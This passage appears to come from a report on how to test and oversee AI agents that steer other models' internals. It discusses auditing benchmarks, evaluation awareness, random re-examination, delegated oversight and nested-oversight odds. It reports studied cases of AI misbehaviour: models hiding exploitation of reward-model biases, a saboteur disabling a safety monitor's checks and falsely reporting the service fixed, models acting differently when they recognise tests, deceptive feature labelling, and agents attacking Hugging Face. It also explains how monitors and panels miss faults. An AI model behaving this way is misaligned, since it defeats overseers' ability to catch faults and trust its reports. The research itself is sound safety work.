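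### A good tool in an agent's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce accurate evidence on its own and still not help the agent that uses it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered the unaided text-continuation tool, the agent never called it. In other runs, the agent saw the evidence but failed to recognize what it meant. For example, one target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. An SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

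Interpretability did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user raised specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, the kind of decoder that answers questions about activations. It found it in 15 runs with each of two tools with a helper model.

A test of a steering system has to cover the whole system. A decoder's accuracy is a poor guide to the agent's accuracy, because the agent may not use the decoder or may misread its output. As Sheshadri and colleagues note, the gap between the two could narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available.

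A newer result in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The team trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They gave this tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and set it a version of Anthropic's hidden-goal challenge. The target model had learned from invented documents that reward models share 52 biases, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. With the NLA, agents could work out that the target knew it was exploiting reward models, even without access to its training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help.

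Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those with access to all of it assumed the fault came from later training and mostly looked there.

### Natural faults

Planted defects may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real users. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a function that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11 but gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

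Karvonen and colleagues then showed Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts like this one and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some versions of the predictor could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions for either target model. The researchers also had another AI agent spend a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings, but this didn't help.

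Their explanation is that a planted behaviour often shows up as an out-of-place concept, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas a natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt. The tools' output tended to include both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. NLA descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

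The predictors weren't allowed to intervene on the target, so this doesn't show that an agent running its own experiments would fail. Some of the changes may also have been impossible for any method to predict. Even so, three tools that had helped with planted defects gave no measurable help with natural ones, which is a good reason to expect a steering agent to do worse on natural defects than its score on planted ones suggests.

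### Clean models mixed in

AuditBench gives the agent ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones. This is reasonable for an auditor whose guesses a person will check, but a steering agent that acted on all ten could make nine unnecessary edits and still count as successful. The test set for a steering agent should include models with no planted defect, for which the correct response is to change nothing.

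False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 models, of which 20 have a serious fault. It finds 90% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would edit 18 faulty models and 49 sound ones, so nearly three-quarters of its edits would be to sound models.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of this kind. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

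The agent would have done much worse alone. Its summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but this evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of results. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Two benign models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both one time in four. Treutlein and colleagues also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. But the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the auditor's job harder.

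### Comparing reports with logs

A steering agent can find the right fault and still give a false account of its work. AuditBench scores only the ten predictions, so it wouldn't detect this. In an example from Treutlein and colleagues, a saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor but disabled its checks and reported that the service was fixed.

Ordinary software should log each experiment the agent runs, each direction and strength it applies, and the target's weights before and after every edit. A reviewer can then compare each statement in the agent's report with the log. Suppose the agent reports that it suppressed one feature for age and tested the edit on 200 patients, but the log shows three changed features and 40 tests. Both claims are false, and the reviewer can tell without interpreting any activations. The reviewer should also look for logged events that the report omits, such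 as five failed edits before the successful one.

The agent must have no way to change the log. This precaution seems fairly basic, given that MechEvalAgent tended to edit the files it was supposed to check. Even with a complete log, reviewers can't tell an honest mistake from deliberate damage, as Barez's example of age and risk factors showed.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a steering agent makes n edits in testing and none is faulty. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

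(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 faulty edits in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests. One failure in 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The tests also have to be independent. If 300 tests consist of 20 variations on each of 15 faults, and the agent handles all variations of a fault alike, they are worth about as much as 15 tests, and the bound is about 18%. AuditBench has the same limitation, because its 896 attempts per tool involve only 14 behaviours.

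The bound also assumes that the tests resemble the real work. A steering agent that can tell tests from real use breaks this assumption in the worst way. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well on them, but makes faulty edits at rate p whenever it thinks the work is real. Testers would then see a failure rate of only

(1 − r) × p

If an agent recognises a fraction r of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves with probability p in the rest, its chance of failing a test is p(1 − r). After 300 clean tests, that chance could be as high as 1%. In that case, p could be 2% if the agent recognises half the tests, 10% if it recognises 90%, and 100% if it recognises 99%. More tests of the same kind would tighten the bound only if r stayed below 1, and r is unknown.

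### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model sometimes says that it suspects a test, but it can also suspect one without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations of alignment and capability.

For each transcript, the researchers generated a description of the activations at each of 50 random tokens in the model's response. They counted the model as aware in that transcript if an AI grader found a reference to testing in any description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations,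 both about designing evaluations.

These percentages can't be used as r in the formula. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the measure is useful for comparing conditions but isn't calibrated, and the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure showed less awareness than the model openly stated, because the sample often missed the relevant passage. The measurements are also of the general-purpose model, and an agent built on it might be more or less likely to recognise a steering task as a test.

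One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real use. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", introduced in March 2026, which measures how easily audit transcripts can be distinguished from real interactions.

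The other remedy is to suppress the model's representation of being tested. Anthropic did this in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. It obtained a steering vector by contrasting a prompt stating that the model was being tested with a matched control prompt, then steered in the opposite direction during nine alignment evaluations. In six of these, the model had shown almost no awareness of being tested even without steering. In the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both stated and measured awareness.

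Someone could do the same to a steering agent and see whether its work got worse. Suppose its rate of faulty edits rose from 0 to 4%. The agent might have been behaving well because it recognised the tests, or the steering might have made it less competent. Steering it with a random vector of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. If that also produced a 4% rate, reduced competence would be the more likely explanation.

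If the failure rate stayed at zero, the suppression might still not have worked. An agent could stop mentioning tests but still recognise them through some representation that the vector didn't affect. The natural way to check is to take another reading of its activations, but that reading may be wrong too.

### Unannounced re-examination

Re-examining the agent's real edits avoids much of this difficulty. People save the target before and after every edit, along with the agent's instructions and report. Later they pick past edits at random, restore both versions of the target, and test them thoroughly. The agent cannot know during an edit whether anyone will examine it, because people haven't yet picked which edits to test.

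Reviewers can check a sample of the system's real edits, so nobody has to design a convincing imitation of its work. If they examine 300 edits chosen at random from a million and find no fault, the 3/n bound on the fault rate across that million is 1%. This assumes that the reviewers catch every faulty edit. If they would catch only half, the bound doubles to 2%.

Comparing these results with those from announced tests would also directly measure whether the agent behaves differently when it knows people are watching. Suppose 300 announced tests produce no faulty edits, while 300 re-examined edits of similar difficulty produce six. If the true rates were equal, all six would fall in the second group only about 1.5% of the time. The agent may have acted differently because it knew it was being tested, or the real work may have been harder in a way people had missed. Either would be a reason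 to stop relying on the announced tests.

Random re-examination is much better at measuring frequent faults than at catching a single disastrous one. If reviewers examine 1% of edits, an agent that makes 300 faulty edits has about a 95% chance of having at least one of them examined, but if it makes only one, there is a 99% chance that one will go unexamined. Re-examination also happens after edits have taken effect, so those with serious consequences need checking beforehand, however good the agent's record is.

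### Using interpretability to check the interpreter

People could also read the steering agent's own activations while it works. They might find that it had recognised a test or was pursuing something it hadn't reported. But they would probably depend on other AI systems to label the features and decode the activations. If the agent needs checking because nobody has established that AI systems read activations correctly, a reading that depends on such systems can't settle the question by itself.

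NLAs make the circle unusually tight. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model they read, so an NLA for a steering agent would be a retrained copy of that agent. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the first stage of training, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the finished descriptions were accurate. (Whether readers from different developers would make different mistakes is a question about shared blind spots.)

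Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably reply that training rewards the describing half for helping to rebuild the activation, so it may report what the activation contains even if the original model would have lied about it. The rebuilding score is also simple arithmetic that doesn't depend on an AI's opinion. But the score applies to a description as a whole. The finished NLAs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in activations while making false claims about the text at a substantial rate. Removing a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

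Some evidence doesn't depend on an AI reading activations correctly. People know the answer in advance when a defect is planted, and they can check a log by comparing two files. Karvonen and colleagues changed a prompt and ran the target again, so a wrong theory about why Gemma misstated the range couldn't affect how often it did so after the inputs were renamed. A complete investigation cost only one or two dollars. Rerunning a model doesn't remove AI judgement entirely, since someone has to recognise the behaviour in each reply, which is easy for a range of numbers and harder for something like tone.

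Training data can also provide outside evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Those examples would be equally strong evidence even if the NLA descriptions had been right only by chance.

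Guessing the cause may not have taken much luck. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases, including this one, in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They found that Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An NLA might still help people reach the right guess sooner, but these cases don't show that people needed one to find the cause.

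This circularity is hardest to escape when testing what the steering agent believes or intends. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety testing, use interpretability for such questions, including whether a model recognised a test without saying so. The cards mostly hedge about how far to trust the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that measured awareness of being tested was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use, as expected if the measure worked, but they had no independent record of what Opus 4.6 believed. A suspicious reading from a steering agent is a good reason to rerun its experiments and re-examine its past edits, but a reassuring reading shouldn't replace either check.

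## What happens to trust when AI systems check AI systems

If a steering agent makes thousands of edits, people won't be able to compare all its reports with its logs and retest all its past edits. Another AI system could do much of this checking, an arrangement called delegated oversight. An overseer is a person or AI system that checks another system's work and can report, correct or stop it. But people have no more reason to trust a new AI overseer than they had to trust the steering agent.

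### The regress

Using AI systems to check other AI systems leads to a regress, in which every overseer seems to need an overseer of its own. Suppose a clinic uses a steering agent to correct its medical model. The agent might misdiagnose a fault, so the clinic has an AI overseer examine every edit. The overseer might approve bad edits, so the clinic has another AI system test the overseer. That system might set tests that are too easy, so something has to check it as well.

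The regress argument depends on three assumptions. People shouldn't rely on an AI system until something has checked it, a check is worthless unless the checker is trustworthy, and only AI systems are available to do the checking. If all three hold, no finite number of overseers is enough. To stop the regress, people have to find a checker that needs no checking, get some value from imperfect checkers, or use something other than an AI system to check.

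An untrustworthy check still seems to have some value. An overseer that catches 80% of bad edits prevents a lot of harm even if nobody has certified it. But people need some idea of whether it catches 80% or 20%, and whether the edits it misses are the ones that matter.

### How economists stopped it

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who will monitor the monitor in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), a paper about why firms exist. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into trucks. Nobody can tell from the total weight loaded how much each man contributed, so either can slack off at the other's expense. Someone could specialise in watching them, but that person could slack off too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed paying the workers agreed amounts and letting the monitor keep whatever is left. If the team earns 100 and the workers receive 80, the monitor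 keeps 20. Careless monitoring that costs the team 10 would halve the monitor's income.

A steered model resembles the two men with the cargo, because we can't tell from a good reply whether the target or the steering system deserves the credit. The solution is harder to apply to AI. An AI overseer doesn't own anything, so the nearest equivalent is to reward it in training for good final results. But measuring whether an edit improved a medical model is harder than counting a firm's leftover money, which is fairly easy, and the measurement may be a poor proxy. The idea applies more directly to the company that runs the system. If the company has to pay for the harm its edits cause, it has a reason to check its overseers properly. That reason is weaker when nobody traces the harm back to an edit, or when the harm costs more than the company owns.

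The economist Leonid Hurwicz began his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), with the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it pointless to set guards over a wife because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz replied that an endless series of corrupt guards is possible but not inevitable. He argued that enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, and he described several ways to achieve this with a finite number of guards.

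Some limits on AI systems can be enforced without another AI system. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, where AI agents corrected faults in open models, the operating system blocked the agents from reading the hidden test data. The evaluation program scored a method only if its code had passed review, and any change to the code cancelled the approval. Programs like these can be simple enough for people to inspect, so the regress of AI systems checking AI systems can stop there. But they enforce only rules that people can state exactly, such as which files an agent may open. They can't determine whether an edit has damaged a model's clinical reasoning.

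Hurwicz also relied on people he called intervenors, who have both the integrity to follow the rules and the power to make others follow them. He thought they existed, though they were perhaps rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose judges from among them. An aligned AI overseer would be an intervenor, but it would be hard to identify, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could have the same record.

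Hurwicz also describes a circular arrangement in which guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. He says this works if being watched makes the guards behave honestly, which is a lot to assume. Three copies of one model could watch each other indefinitely and all approve the same mistake.

His example of a sting operation is more useful. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. The extra levels of supervision achieved nothing, because the same bribes had corrupted all of them. Higher officials, probably acting out of ambition, set up a sting that led to arrests. The AI equivalent is to slip planted defects into an overseer's ordinary work and see whether it reports them. This needs no assumption about the overseer's motives, provided that it can't tell which defects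 are planted. (Hurwicz's remaining answer, voters who remove bad officials, puts people at the end of the chain.)

All these answers except the physical barriers treat the problem mainly as one of motive. The corrupt inspectors knew what a bribe was, and a stronger incentive could have made them refuse it. An AI overseer may instead fail to recognise a bad edit, and threats would not help it recognise one. Penalties during training can improve its judgement, but only on faults the trainers already know how to identify.

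### Chains and panels

How much trust survives delegation depends on how people arrange the overseers. In a chain, each system vouches for the one below it. If each of three levels has a 95% chance of being sound, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three are sound is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

If each level independently has a 95% chance of being sound, a ten-level chain has a 60% chance of being sound throughout. For a three-level chain to reach 95%, each level would need a 98.3% chance. These figures slightly understate the reliability of a chain that only inspects, since a good steering system still makes good edits even if someone tested its overseer badly. They are more appropriate when each level helps to build or train the next, because a fault can then spread to every later level.

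In a panel, several overseers examine the same work. Suppose that three checkers each miss 20% of bad edits and that people reject an edit if any checker objects. If the misses are independent, all three miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 8 bad edits in 1,000. A panel therefore adds safety where a chain loses it, but only if the checkers make different mistakes.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, a fault that several overseers all miss for the same reason. One bad edit in ten falls in the blind spot, and everyone misses it. Of the other nine-tenths, each checker independently misses one in nine. Each checker still misses 20% overall, but the proportion that all three miss is now

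0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

Suppose three AI checkers each miss 20% of bad edits to another model's internals. About 8 bad edits in 1,000 would get past all three if their misses were independent, but about 101 would if the checkers shared a blind spot covering 10% of bad edits. Adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly help. Ten with the shared blind spot would still miss 10%, while ten independent checkers would all miss only about one bad edit in ten million. A different kind of checker could help much more. Adding a fixed program that caught half of all bad edits, regardless of what the others missed, would cut the original three's misses from about 10% to 5%.

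Panels also raise more false alarms. If each checker independently objects to 5% of good edits, a panel of three will reject 14% of them when one objection is enough. Requiring two objections would cut false alarms to 0.7%, but the panel would then miss 10.4% of bad edits even if the checkers were fully independent. The choice of voting rule can therefore reduce safety about as much as a shared blind spot can.

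### How alike are real models?

Real models share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and calculated how many independent judges would carry the same information:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent ones. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The three checkers with the invented blind spot have a correlation of 0.44, which is only slightly higher than this panel's.

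All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these unanimous errors, the judges found a contradiction where there was none, which suggests a shared bias as well as hard questions. Some of the overlap could come from items whose official answer is wrong, since judges who all answered correctly would be marked wrong.

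*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a more varied panel of judges helped somewhat, but varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors. Its ten judges were worth about 3.51 independent ones, so even a unanimous verdict contained much less evidence than it appeared to. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. On one dataset, judges from the same family were clearly more alike than judges from different families, but the full panel was still worth only 3.36 independent judges.

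*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, measuring similarity by how much the models' mistakes overlapped. It also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. People are likely to want the most capable overseers for the most capable steering agents, so they may choose overseers that share more of the agents' blind spots.

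This is relevant to much of the work on AI overseers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and later confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. The monitoring may still have been useful, but it could have missed the same things the agents misunderstood. Occasional audits by people or a different kind of test would give some idea of how often this happens.

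None of these judges examined activations or edits, so the exact correlations may not apply to steering. Pairwise correlations can also miss dependence because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, results in a group can depend on each other even when no pair does. Suppose that checkers A and B each miss half of all faults, independently of each other, and that C misses a fault exactly when A and B both miss it or both catch it. C also misses half, and every pair is independent. But a quarter of the faults get past all three, compared with an eighth if all three were independent.

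The similarities described so far are accidental. Lermen and colleagues showed in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025) that AI systems that label features can also deliberately mislead the AI systems that check their labels. A clinic that measured a panel's error rates on honest work couldn't assume the same rates would apply if the steering system were trying to deceive the panel.

### Overseeing a stronger system

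If the steering agent is more capable than its overseer, the odds depend on how large the gap is and how much the task favours the overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure both. They treated oversight as a contest and gave each side an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. The overseer's probability of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

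where G is the overseer's rating in the contest and H is its opponent's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating in a contest also depends on its general ability. Engels and colleagues propose that extra ability makes no difference until a model can play at all, then improves its rating steadily, and stops helping once the model plays as well as possible. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however capable they are otherwise.

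People could try to divide a large gap into smaller ones. In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger system still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. The theory is simplest when both sides gain one contest point for each extra point of general ability. Let D be the total gap in ability, n the number of steps and A the overseer's advantage against an equally able opponent. At each step, the opponent is D/n points more able, and the overseer gets A points back:

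P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

For a total gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 16.8% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

Engels and colleagues also prove that adding steps makes oversight less likely to succeed when the overseer has no advantage. When it has one, extra steps help up to a point, and they help more when the gap is large. With a gap of 1,200 and an advantage of 400, a single step succeeds 1% of the time and six steps succeed about 19% of the time, which is a big improvement but still too low to rely on. At a gap of 400, the overseer's advantage matters far more than the number of steps.

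Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games against each other. They used the fitted ratings to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains more from extra ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
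| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is by far the highest, but it is hardly better than chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The success rates fall further as the gap between overseer and opponent grows. More hopefully, overseers gained more from extra ability than their opponents did in three of the four games. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, the opponent gained more. Stronger models were better at producing a hidden fault that worked, but the faults weren't any harder to notice.

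The percentages are rough guides at most. The opponents were models told to cheat, and those models are now fairly old. The measure of general ability was a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. The calculation also multiplies the steps as if they were independent, so a shared blind spot could make the real odds better or worse. The overseers had to judge from text, while an overseer of a steering agent can also consult logs, restore old versions of the target and run its own tests. These extra tools should increase A, but we can't estimate by how much from these games.

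Even a good success rate wears away if people have to repeat the process. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to half:

half-life = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that one round of oversight fails in a way that people can't undo, and τ is the time between rounds. If p is 5% and people introduce a new generation of systems every six months, the half-life is about 13.5 rounds, or a little under seven years.

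### Why delegation might shrink the problem

Supporters of delegation reply that the overseer often has a large advantage, because checking work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, relies partly on this point in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He proposes first building an AI system just capable and aligned enough to help with alignment research, then using it to align more capable systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more cautious in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), but he sees some hope in automating experimental work first. Experiments give feedback, and their results could make it safer to automate conceptual work, which is harder to judge.

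Bowkis and colleagues, critics of the plan, describe a version in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess whether the next is scheming. This version requires that the first generation isn't scheming, and it is most plausible if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last.

The argument fits steering fairly well. An overseer only needs to test one proposed edit on suitable patients, rather than find the right feature among 131,072 candidates. It can be an older, weaker model that people have studied for longer and that is less able to plan a deception. Its output can be as simple as "approve" or "reject", with a list of test cases that anyone can rerun. People can also test an AI overseer in ways they could never test Hurwicz's officials, such as showing it the same case a thousand times with no memory of the previous attempts, or changing one detail to see whether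 its verdict changes.

If each level is easier to check than the one below, the regress ends at a level people can check themselves. Suppose people would need 1,000 hours to check a year's edits, 100 hours to check an AI overseer that examines the edits, and 10 hours to check a second overseer that tests the first. People would then have to do only the 10-hour check. But if checking the first overseer also took 1,000 hours, because people had to redo its work to know whether it was right, delegation would save no time. Much of the disagreement is about which case is more typical.

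There is some evidence that a slightly weaker system can help to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The early Opus scored 158 on a standard capability index, and Sonnet scored 156. In about 60 hours Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data, the best of which had only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet had been trying to raise the model's score on this same audit, so the result may overstate how well the method works. The researchers add that the result covers only the ten faults they measured and doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

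### Why it might hide the problem

Delegation could also remove the easy work and leave people with a false impression of the harder work. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if people can verify the result, and fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. Checking whether a program runs is crisp, but judging whether people can learn anything about a large model from an experiment on a smaller one is fuzzy, and experts could agree on the wrong answer.

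A good average can hide this. Suppose a steering agent makes 1,000 mistakes, 900 crisp and 100 fuzzy, and an overseer catches 99% of the crisp ones and half of the fuzzy ones. The overseer catches 941 mistakes in total, but 50 of the 59 it misses are fuzzy, the kind people are least likely to notice themselves.

The errors may also be unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but a model could also pick up on subtler clues that no reviewer would check.

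Individually sound results can also lead to an unsound conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would be strong evidence, but these may all be wrong together if they rely on the same theory of how models behave. People could make the evidence easier to combine by asking an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but they would then depend on the agent's choice.

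Science has often recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists eventually gave up the idea because of experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can't count on recovering this way with powerful AI systems, because the experiment that exposes the mistake could be the deployment of a dangerous model. This argument is weaker for a steering system whose edits people can reverse, because the clinic can restore the old model and learn from the error if it notices the error in time.

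One common proposal is to break a fuzzy task into smaller questions that are easier to judge. For example, two AI systems could debate whether a conclusion is right until they reach one point on which it depends, and a person could then judge that point. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgement. They also say that existing methods can't satisfactorily combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. They suggest testing such methods on questions that an expert can answer but a non-expert can't. The expert's answer would show whether an AI system had helped the non-expert or had only made a mistake more convincing.

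### One model, two results

Two studies from 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions, although both used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents succeeded on all ten faults. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both.

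| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce ten known faults in open models | Answer two open research questions |
| Standard of success | Benchmarks that people had chosen | The judgement of experts on each question |
| Attempts | About 150 methods per fault, with roughly 30 minutes of training each | One main run per question, lasting six days |
| Result | Improvement on all ten, including on hidden benchmarks | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

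Chen and colleagues also compared their agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas in total for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The best of 150 noisy scores will also tend to look better than it is. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each to run, compared with the $150 an hour each person received.

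One question in Kirgis and colleagues' study was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt, which is close to steering. The other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on running language models, as well as computing power for experiments. The agents handled all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One argued from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed, which a reviewer called a huge leap. The agents also spent less than half of their $3,000. Another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

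AI checking worked better in that study than the rejections might suggest. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check them, caught all five. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a paper in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts firmly rejected, and it mixed the most serious problems with minor ones. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to another AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. An overseer can therefore find the right fault and still have little effect if the system it oversees decides how to respond.

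Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper, because neither paper was good enough to accept. A useful follow-up would give the same reviewers some good papers too. The study also covered only two questions, the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

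The two studies are compatible. When people have already defined a fault and built good tests for it, AI agents can search for a remedy faster and more cheaply than people, and simple programs can do much of the checking. This supports delegating work such as reducing a known bias in a medical model. When the agent has to decide what counts as evidence, as in Kirgis and colleagues' task, the same model does much worse. Finding out whether another system has a hidden goal is more like that task. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

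Neither study found the failure that most worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which an AI system's work is wrong and everyone believes it. The rejected papers reported their negative results fairly honestly, and the experts saw the problems. But those experts had spent months on the same questions, and most people who approve a steering agent's work will not have.

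## What people can still check and decide

People at the end of a chain of AI overseers still have to decide what to do, usually from evidence that an AI system has chosen and summarised for them. In the summer of 2026, three researchers had to do this after a real incident, and they published an account of how far they trusted the result.

### More than anyone could read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000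 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript and about 65 working years for all of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed layers of sub-agents. The work used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents' summaries ran to well over a thousand pages, which was still too much for people to check properly.

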